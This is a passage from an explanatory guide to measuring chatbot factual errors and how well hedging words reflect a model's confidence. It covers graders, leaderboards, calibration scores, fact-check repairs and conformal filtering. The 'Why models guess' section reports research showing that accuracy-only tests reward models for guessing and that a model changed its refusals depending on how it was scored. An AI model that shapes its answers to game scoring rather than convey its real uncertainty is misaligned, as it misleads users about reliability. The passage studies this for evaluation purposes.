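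OpenAI had people check some of the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but it doesn't provide the two rates needed for a correction. The grader marked no more than 13% of any model's claims as incorrect, so in a random sample of ordinary claims, errors that only the grader caught could hardly account for most of a 25% disagreement. The checked sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, in which case the 75% figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary ones.

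If the grader treats both models' claims alike, its mistakes shrink the gap between GPT-5 and o3 without reversing it. The ratio of their error rates is much less certain than the ranking. If the grader catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, the real error rates would be 5.6% for GPT-5 and 15.9% for o3, so o3's would be about three times as high. If it also wrongly flags 4% of correct claims, the real rates would be 0.7% and 11.4%, and o3's would be about seventeen times as high.

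Figures for later models can't be compared directly with GPT-5's launch figures. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives incorrect-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of answers with a major error are 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. At launch, GPT-5 had 4.5% and 4.8% on these measures, so its incorrect-claim rate fell by three quarters while its major-error rate rose by half. The prompts, the grader or the version of the model must have changed in between. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5's original 4.5% would therefore suggest an improvement several times larger than the newer card's own comparison shows.

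OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and published only relative results. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Read literally, the first figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were correct, since 1.23 times anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant 23% fewer errors.

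The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that a test like this should slightly favour any new model, because its questions come from the old models' failures. A new model that was no better overall would fail on a somewhat different set. *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, by Peters, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. The result on flagged conversations has the same problem. Without the starting rate, readers also can't tell whether a halving is from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

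OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against directly comparing its safety evaluation results with scores from earlier cards, because graders, datasets and other details of the evaluations change. The same reasoning applies to factual accuracy scores.

Anthropic's published results use other tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. It answered 12.1% incorrectly on a twelve-language test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's creators collected them. The 70.2% figure can't be turned into an error rate because it doesn't show how the other 29.8% divides between wrong answers and refusals.

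### Vectara's leaderboard

The software company Vectara ranks models by how often they add unsupported material when they summarise an article. A detection model called HHEM checks whether each article supports its summary. According to DEV.co, the current version of the test uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, which Vectara keeps private. That makes it harder for developers to train models on the articles, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

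Hobbs and Hinson report that in the table of 22 October 2026, the rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better than all of them at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, against 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test measures whether a summary stays within its article, so worse scores for newer models don't show that they know fewer facts. A newer model may lose points for adding background that is true. It may also write longer summaries, which leave more room for error. The detector may also be at fault. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for Vectara's second leaderboard, in which a judge model works from examples that people have labelled.

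The older version of the test was far easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.1% in Vectara's April 2025 table, which tested an experimental release, and 7.0% in the later table. The later table used different articles and a newer detector, and perhaps a different release of the model, so the increase isn't evidence that Gemini got worse.

### Why these rates can't be compared

The same model can have an error rate of 1% or 40%, depending on the test. The figures below all come from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch, including its charts for the tests without browsing.

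| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5 with thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about broad concepts, no browsing | Claims with an error | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Biographies, no browsing | Claims with an error | 3.7% | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, browsing on | Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, browsing on | Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| SimpleQA, no browsing | Questions answered wrongly | 40% | 46% |

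Most of the spread comes from the questions. SimpleQA's are deliberately hard, while an open request doesn't require particular facts, so a model can answer with those it is more likely to get right. Browsing helps a model look things up, but the lowest rates here came from tests without it, so question difficulty must have mattered more.

The error rate also depends on whether you count claims or answers. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and an answer contains about 7.5 claims, roughly 29% of answers would have at least one error, assuming errors are independent. OpenAI's figure for answers is 4.8% because it counts only major errors. Two averages of the same verdicts can also differ. The base model in Amatya and colleagues' study averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per biography, or 43%, but its average precision per biography was 35%, because that average gives a short, bad biography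 the same weight as a long, good one.

The tests also define "error" differently. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT-style prompts flags factual mistakes. Vectara's detector flags anything the article doesn't support, even if it's true, while VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if ten search results fail to back it. In OpenAI's tests on concepts and biographies, o3 listed only the claims relevant to the prompt, then marked each one true, false or unsure. It could also see the original answer while checking, so the answer's tone could have influenced the verdicts.

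A fair comparison of two models needs the same prompts, extractor, evidence and grader, preferably in the same session, with people checking a sample of the verdicts for each model. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing any score with the number of claims, the refusal rate and a second score that leaves out irrelevant claims. With those figures, a reader can tell whether a model improved by making fewer mistakes or by saying less.

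## Testing whether confident wording predicts truth

Once every claim has a tone rating and a verdict, an evaluator can count how many unhedged claims received each verdict, keeping "not enough evidence" separate from "refuted".

The Curie passage has only six claims, too few to show a pattern. The table below uses an invented report with 200 claims, all settled.

| Wording | Claims | False | Share false | Share of the text | Share of the errors |
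|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 80 | 12 | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain | 90 | 12 | 13% | 45% | 40% |
| Hedge | 30 | 6 | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

An editor who checked only the strengthened claims would check 40% of the text and find 40% of the errors. Checking 80 claims picked at random would find as many errors on average. The overconfidence rate of 15% equals the error rate of the whole text, so it is not evidence that strengthened claims are wrong more often than others.

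Hedged claims appear to have a slightly higher error rate than the rest, but with only six errors among 30 hedged claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. An evaluator would need roughly 900 claims in each group to reliably tell an error rate of 15% from one of 20%.

One number can summarize the table, the share of true-false pairs in which the true claim has the more confident wording, with ties counted as half. Pairing every true claim with every false one gives 170 × 30 = 5,100 pairs. The true claim has the more confident wording in 1,692 pairs, and both claims have the same kind of wording in 1,896. The share is therefore (1,692 + 948) / 5,100, or 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Earlier sections used the same measure for internal confidence, so the two are directly comparable.

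### How often "fairly certain" is right

Three groups may be too coarse, since answers marked "fairly certain" and "possibly" could differ greatly in accuracy. Marker accuracy is the share of answers containing a particular marker that are correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the marker's accuracy is 80%. A reader who knew this could take "fairly certain" to mean an 80% chance of being correct, whatever the phrase means in ordinary English, as long as the figure stayed the same across subjects.

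How often a model is right when it uses a particular confidence marker, such as "I'm fairly certain", varies with the questions it is answering. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics, medicine and law. They measured how often answers with each marker were right on one part of a dataset, then used that rate to predict the accuracy of answers with the same marker elsewhere. The predictions missed by an average of 8.17 percentage points on another part of the same dataset and 17.73 points on a different dataset. With an error of that size, answers with a marker that were right 80% of the time on trivia could easily be right only 62% of the time on law.

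When models were asked to state their confidence as a number, the average error was 16.60 points. Verbal markers of confidence did better than numbers within a dataset for six of the seven models. Across datasets they did worse for six of the seven, though by little more than a point on average. Neither method is good enough for deciding whether to believe a claim in an unfamiliar field.

The order of the markers didn't carry over well between datasets either. When Liu and colleagues ranked each model's markers by accuracy on two datasets, the correlation between the rankings averaged 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. Even if answers with "fairly certain" are right more often than those with "probably" on a history quiz, the reverse may hold on a medical exam. A marker's accuracy did follow the difficulty of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. On an easy quiz, answers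 with "fairly certain" are usually right mainly because most answers to that quiz are right.

The study also counts it as a failure that very few markers had an accuracy below 10%. That seems too harsh. A model that picks blindly between yes and no is right half the time, so many answers marked "I'm only guessing" would still be right. The main result doesn't depend on this point, but it comes from short English answers to exam-style questions, with prompts that told the model to use markers.

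Marker accuracy is therefore worth measuring only in the field where someone will use it, and only for common markers. The study's analysis of rankings included markers that occurred as few as ten times. With ten occurrences, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and with 100 the margin is still about 8 points.

### Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

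Faithful expression is a different test, in which the standard is the model's internal confidence and truth plays no part. Resampling is the usual way to estimate internal confidence for a written claim:

1. Ask the model the same question again, for example ten times.
2. Have a judge model count how many of the new answers contradict the claim.
3. Subtract that share from 1 to get the internal confidence.
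4. Rate the expressed confidence of the original wording from 0 to 1.
5. Take the gap between the two numbers, ignoring its sign, and subtract it from 1 to get the faithfulness score.

Suppose four of ten new answers contradict "Marie Curie was born in Kraków", giving an internal confidence of 0.6. In the section on rating tone, the plain sentence scored 0.95 for expressed confidence, so the gap is 0.35 and the faithfulness score is 0.65. Rewording the sentence to sound about 60% sure would close the gap, but the city would still be wrong.

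This method counts a new biography that doesn't mention a claim as agreeing with it, so an invented street address that appears in none of the new biographies can get an internal confidence of 1. Resampling works better on direct questions, because each new answer has to address the point.

On a plain average of these scores, a model that always sounds sure would do well if most of its claims had high internal confidence. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced a score called cMFG that corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands of internal confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages the faithfulness scores within each band, then averages the bands. Low-confidence bands therefore count as much as high-confidence ones, however few answers they contain.

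A perfect score is 1, and the usual reading of 0.5 is that wording and internal confidence are unrelated. The 0.5 comes from a model that always sounds completely certain. Its gap is about 0.95 in the lowest band and 0.05 in the highest, averaging 0.5. But a model with a constant, less certain tone also conveys nothing about individual answers, and it scores higher. For a constant expressed confidence d, the result is

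cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

which gives 0.71 when d is 0.7 and 0.75 when d is 0.5.

One range quoted for leading models' cMFG scores in 2026 is 0.5 to 0.7. A model whose tone never changed could score anywhere in that range, depending on whether the tone was fully confident or slightly hedged, so a cMFG score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A simple baseline is the score recalculated after randomly shuffling the tone ratings among the answers. If the real score is no higher than the shuffled one, the wording conveys nothing about the model's confidence in particular answers.

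### Letting each model define its own markers

These scores rely on human ideas of how sure a phrase sounds. But a model might use phrases in its own consistent way, such as writing "perhaps" only when its internal confidence is high, and readers could learn that usage. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this consistency on 11 datasets with 13 models, ranging from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

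The study replaces the human ratings with marker internal confidence, the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker. It treats plain sentences as a separate category. As with marker accuracy, it uses the figure from one set of questions to predict the figure for another. The table gives the average prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well the ranking of markers carried over between datasets, with and without plain sentences.

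| Model | Miss, same dataset | Miss, other datasets | Ranking, with plain sentences | Ranking, markers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Averaged over all 13 models, the error is about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. Some of the 0.12 is unavoidable because sentences that share a marker differ in internal confidence. The increase to 0.20 comes from the change in subject matter.

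The last two columns of the table show the more useful result. With plain sentences included, most models' rankings stay fairly steady from one dataset to another. Without them, four of the five models lose most or a large part of that consistency. The presence of a hedge seems to be a stable sign of the model's internal confidence, but the choice of hedge is a much weaker one. An editor should be slow to treat "probably" and "possibly" in a chatbot's answer as different degrees of doubt.

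A small error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers all went with nearly the same internal confidence, which made their values easy to predict. The ranking of its markers carried over poorly (0.32).

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could give them more chances to detect and express uncertainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, some with reasoning training and some without, on five sets of difficult problems. They rated the tone of each step and estimated the model's internal confidence from its hidden states, from the probabilities of its words, and by resampling, in which they gave the model its own earlier steps and had it write the next one ten times.

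The table shows two of the reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Tone is the average expressed confidence of the steps.

| Problems | DeepSeek: right | DeepSeek: tone | QwQ: right | QwQ: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| AIME (olympiad mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
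| SuperGPQA (graduate science) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

The DeepSeek model's wording was about as confident on the expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time, as on the legal ones, where it was right 76% of the time. Both models used more confident wording on graduate science than on law, although their science answers were far less accurate. Differences in how the subjects are written probably explain part of this, because a line of algebra is normally a plain statement whether or not it helps solve the problem. A reader comparing the tone of reasoning traces from different fields would still get the wrong impression of which answers were more likely to be right.

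To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions of them trained to reason. The training by itself didn't make expressed confidence more faithful. Prompts that help ordinary models mostly didn't help the reasoning models either. These included one from MetaFaith, a method for getting models to hedge when they are unsure. The matched pairs were small models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

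The three estimates of internal confidence often differed for the same text. For QwQ on the expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from word probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. The choice of estimate also changed which model looked more faithful. DeepSeek scored higher than QwQ when confidence was estimated from hidden states (0.771 to 0.734), but lower when it was estimated from resampling (0.660 to 0.674).

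These scores come from a variant called cMFG*, which covers only the range of internal confidence that a model shows. This avoids empty bands but makes 0.5 even less useful as a baseline. If internal confidence ran evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, answers with a constant tone of 0.7 would differ from it by only 0.1 on average and score 0.9. The disagreement between tone and difficulty in the table supports the claim that reasoning models are unfaithful better than these scores do.

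### A faithful model can still be wrong

In the example from the first section, nineteen of twenty answers give Kraków, so internal confidence is 0.95. The plain sentence also scores 0.95, so the claim gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1 even though it is false.

Wording that matched a model's internal confidence exactly would separate true claims from false ones no better than that confidence does, which typically scores 0.70 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Keeping only its most confident answers, so that just 5% of those kept were wrong, would discard 52% of the correct answers at a score of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss would fall below 5% only at a score of 0.95 or higher, which no method they found has reached on questions of this kind.

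Although the simulated model is well calibrated, its wording is a poor guide to which claims are true. A developer's claim that a model is calibrated is therefore weak evidence that its wording can guide a fact-checker.

### Does tone keep some ranking information?

One could still argue that wording doesn't need to match exact probabilities, only to rank claims so that the ones that sound least sure are wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues, who compared numerical self-ratings with internal probabilities in 30 models, take a similar view. They describe self-reported confidence as a "lossy channel", which can preserve part of the order even when the numbers are wrong.

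In the study, more varied ratings tended to follow a model's internal confidence better, though that didn't make them calibrated. If a model rates nearly every answer 8 or 10 out of 10, its ratings can't show which answers it doubts. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the same kind of model without that training. Their ratings followed internal confidence slightly better on average (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

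The evidence that self-ratings work better on easier tasks is weaker than the study's summary implies. The data from all eight classification tasks don't establish whether the relation is positive or negative. It became significant only when the researchers left out one task, about humorous misspellings of names. They present that result as a check rather than their main finding. The study also measured how well the ratings agree with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't directly show that the ratings rank true claims above false ones.

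The results partly support the view that a confident tone signals accuracy. Confident answers did better than hedged ones in the exams given to models from 2023, and strengtheners somewhat predicted accuracy for GPT-4o in the five-language study. On SimpleQA, though, GPT-5's tone predicted accuracy no better than guessing, and the best of the ten models reached 0.76 without a prompt to hedge.

A second invented report provides a comparison for that score. It has the same 200 claims and 30 errors as the first, but its hedges are better placed.

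| Wording | Claims | False | Share of the text | Share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 80 | 4 | 40% | 13% |
| Plain | 90 | 11 | 45% | 37% |
| Hedge | 30 | 15 | 15% | 50% |

The pairwise score for this table is also 0.76. An editor who checked only the 30 hedged claims would find half the errors with 15% of the work. The other half would remain in the confidently worded claims, where readers are least likely to catch them.

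So the reply is right about some models, but an editor can't assume it is right about the model that wrote the text. Checking a few hundred claims from the same model and field would show which of the two tables is closer to that model's results. Even in the better case, the tone is a reason to check hedged claims first, but it doesn't justify skipping the plain ones.

### Why models guess

If models often have some sense of their own uncertainty, it is odd that they express so little of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI, propose one explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their explanation has two parts, one about how false statements arise and one about why they persist.

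The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce false statements even if the text contains none. Imagine an equal mixture of valid statements from the text and random false ones. Someone sorts them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The sorting will make some mistakes, and the proof ties their rate to the rate at which the model writes errors:

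error rate ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. The middle term is small for facts such as birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and the error rate must be high. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

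Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but according to the second part of the explanation, the usual tests discourage this. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score, and developers who choose models by their scores will choose it.

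OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| Result | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, of the questions answered | 46% | 24% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5 thinking mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5 thinking mini a score of −4 and o4-mini a score of −51. The example clearly shows the flaw in scoring by accuracy alone, but it can't show that this scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

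A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), offers a better test of the incentive. The team had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and gave no final answer if the two replies disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers with the safeguard, but also fewer right ones, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. The team also reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark answers only as right or wrong.

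The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of three points for each error gives the same threshold, since the break-even probability for a penalty of L is L / (1 + L). When the question instead stated that only correct answers would earn credit, the GPT-5 mini model that had so often declined to answer became more accurate than o4-mini. Evidently, it had been declining questions on which it could guess when the scoring favoured guessing.

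The way tests treat "I don't know" explains missing refusals better than missing hedges. A grader that looks only for the right date should accept "probably 30 September" as readily as "30 September", so a model loses no marks by including "probably". The pressure against hedges may come partly from other sources, such as the judge models described earlier that rejected correct answers because they were hedged. Both kinds of grading favour plain, specific answers, but changing how tests treat "I don't know" would fix only the first.

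### People scoring chatbots on both counts

Nearly all the evidence so far depends on judge models and exam questions. An exception is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 as the first report of the AI Trust Benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They were the kind of questions the public asks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff assessed the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits.

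Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The failures were mostly old facts presented as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives several examples:

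- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.
- Several chatbots gave 2025 as the year England last won a major football trophy on some days, which is correct, and 2022 on others.
- On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August.

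The boat figure is an example of a confident error that is hard to spot. It is exact, the subtraction is correct, and it is wrong only because it covers one day too many.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, concluded that answers have the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. That fits the research, but it is a summary by people who read the answers, not a measured correlation. The transparency criterion also covers sources and the separation of fact from opinion, so an answer could score poorly on it without sounding too sure. Ten weeks of daily questions to five chatbots could produce thousands of answers, but they would cover only 22 questions, all chosen with British users in mind.

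Repeating the questions every day is also a crude form of resampling. When a chatbot's answer alternates between 2022 and 2025, its internal confidence is probably low, and a faithful answer would include a hedge. But the chatbots may also have found different web pages or received updates between days, so daily changes don't reliably show how much a single model's answers would vary.

A stronger claim appears in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI, a start-up, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and announced in May 2026 that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. If so, polish would be a warning sign rather than just uninformative. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and professional-looking answers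 may contain more errors just because they are longer and make more claims. Counting errors per claim, as in the table of 200, would show whether length explains the whole effect.

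## Correcting the wording after the check

Once each claim has a verdict, an editor can start correcting the text. The editor keeps a supported claim, worded about as firmly as its source. The editor replaces a refuted claim with the correct fact, or deletes the claim if nobody can find that fact or the text doesn't need it. There are more options for a claim that the evidence couldn't settle.

Suppose the search found good evidence that Curie was a professor in Paris, but only one newspaper obituary as evidence that she was the first woman in such a post. The editor could repair the sentence in four ways.

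| Repair | Result | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "She was probably the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris." | Keeps the detail and warns the reader | Readers disagree about what "probably" means |
| Generalise | "She became a professor at the University of Paris." | Claims only what the evidence supports | Loses the most interesting part |
| Name the source | "One obituary called her the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris." | Lets readers judge the source | Lends weight to a source that may be wrong |
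| Delete | No sentence | Can't be wrong | Loses a true statement |

Generalising is usually the safest of these if the less specific claim is still useful. A hedge suits a claim that is probably true and that readers would miss if it were cut. If an error could hurt someone, as with a drug dose, the claim should be left out until someone can confirm it.

Hedging a refuted claim is the wrong way to correct it. "Marie Curie was possibly born in Kraków" implies that her birthplace is in doubt, when the biographies agree on Warsaw. Readers would still be given the wrong city, and the next checker would find the hedged sentence harder to refute. "She was born in what is now Poland" is true but leaves out the city, which the editor already knows. If good sources disagree, as they do about where Curie died, the text can report the disagreement.

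### Matching hedges to measured confidence

An editor who decides to hedge still has to choose how strongly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes an automatic way to do this. Despite its name, the method retrieves hedging phrases and not evidence about the claim:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. A judge model groups the answers by meaning, and the first answer in the largest group becomes the draft.
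2. The share of answers in that group serves as the model's confidence. The method can also start from word probabilities or from the draft's tone.
3. A formula, fitted to questions with known answers, rescales this confidence to match how often the model is right.
4. A program searches a list of hedging phrases, each with ratings of how confident it sounds, for the five closest to the rescaled confidence.
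5. A language model rewrites the draft with the help of those phrases, without changing its meaning.

The formula in step 3 is

new confidence = σ(w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where p is the old confidence, w and b are the fitted numbers, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.6, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.7. If nineteen of twenty answers gave Kraków, the method would then produce something like "Marie Curie was probably born in Kraków". Across many answers, that wording would match the model's accuracy better, but this answer would still be wrong.

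The study tested five open models on three sets of questions. With confidence based on repeated answers, the rewriting cut calibration error (the average gap between how sure the answers sounded and how often they were right) by 45% to 59%. A measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right also fell, by 22% to 66%. The study calls this measure "faithfulness", but it compares the wording with the truth, not with the model's internal confidence. When the researchers fitted the formula on one set of questions and used it on another, calibration error still fell by 30% to 62%.

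Human readers might notice less improvement, because the same three small models rated both the phrases in the list and the rewritten answers. The list does seem to help, since the rewriting model's wording followed the target confidence less closely when it had to choose its own hedges.

An editor could use the same idea with evidence in place of repeated answers, although the study didn't test this. People would research a random sample of the unsettled claims more thoroughly and count how many were true. If about 70% were true, a phrase that readers take to mean 70% would be a fair hedge for the rest.

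### Prompting the model to express its own doubt

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts to bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence. A strong model, such as GPT-4o, first writes a set of instructions from a "master" prompt. A developer then adds these instructions to the answering model's system prompt, the text it receives before each conversation, and also asks the model to express any uncertainty. The most effective instructions describe the answering model as highly aware of how reliable its own knowledge is, and include examples of uncertain wording. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals.

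The instructions improved faithful expression by up to 61% and left accuracy largely unchanged. Human annotators chose the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a simple request to express uncertainty. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's cMFG score, the measure of faithful expression from the previous section, was 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the instructions. Instructions that gave examples of hedges but didn't describe self-awareness produced scores of 0.68 to 0.69, so the examples probably account for most of the gain.

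A model that hedged every answer equally could also score 0.75, so this result doesn't prove that the model hedged the answers that needed it. MetaFaith also changes how a model writes its next draft rather than correcting the current one, so someone still has to check the new draft.

### When the two goals conflict

Rewording a sentence to match the model's accuracy can make it a less accurate reflection of the model's internal confidence. The wording of the Kraków sentence matched an internal confidence of 0.95. Rewording it to sound only 70% sure would bring it closer to the model's real accuracy, but it would then understate the model's internal confidence by 0.25.

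Liu and colleagues found such a conflict when they added three methods for improving calibration to the simple request for uncertainty. They tested four models on four datasets, giving 16 comparisons per method.

| Added method | What it does | cMFG score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | Adjusts confidence with one fitted number | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | Has the model list facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17 to 0.29 |
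| SAR | Gives more weight to relevant words when estimating confidence | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Temperature scaling raised the score in eight comparisons and lowered it in five, so not every such method does harm. The very low scores probably exaggerate the conflict. If a model's answers covered the full range of internal confidence, even the worst possible wording would score at least 0.2. The SAR confidence values must therefore have been bunched together, and part of the drop may come from how SAR estimates confidence rather than from the wording.

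An editor preparing a factual text should follow the evidence where it conflicts with the model's confidence. Someone reading a biography wants to know where Curie was born, and once a checker has found the city, the model's confidence in its answer is of little use.

### Removing claims to meet a target

Conformal back-off deletes a text's least certain claims, using a cut-off that limits how often the remaining text contains an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method. Suppose a publisher wants at least 90% of its machine-written biographies to be free of errors:

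1. The model writes 99 biographies. A program splits them into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People mark every claim as right or wrong.
3. For each biography, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are right, and would stay right if the cut-off rose further.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. In each new biography, it deletes the claims that score below that cut-off and joins the rest into a text.

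A new biography also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows what it is. If the biography comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and the chosen cut-off is then high enough. In general, for an allowed failure rate α,

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

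With n labelled texts, step 4 takes the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. It kept most of the original claims.

The guarantee applies to whole texts, on average. It doesn't promise 90% for every subject, so biographies of famous people could do better and those of obscure people much worse. It also depends on several assumptions:

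- The new texts and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. A publisher that calibrates on scientists and then writes about footballers breaks this assumption.
- The labels are right. Any error in the reference source carries over into the guarantee.
- A text is correct if each of its claims is. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to be coherent, which matters in a proof, where one step can depend on another that the filter has deleted.
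- The method can delete everything, because sometimes no claim is safe to keep.

Even if all of these hold, the Kraków error could survive. If its confidence score were 0.95, it would pass a cut-off of 0.8, while a true claim about the professorship with a score of 0.6 would not. The passage would then be one of the 10% that can fail under the guarantee.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models given a reference text. The guarantee failed when the new data differed from the calibration data or contained distractors. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found, on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, that changing a model's settings after calibration can also break exchangeability. A publisher should therefore recalibrate after changing the model, its settings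 or the subject matter.

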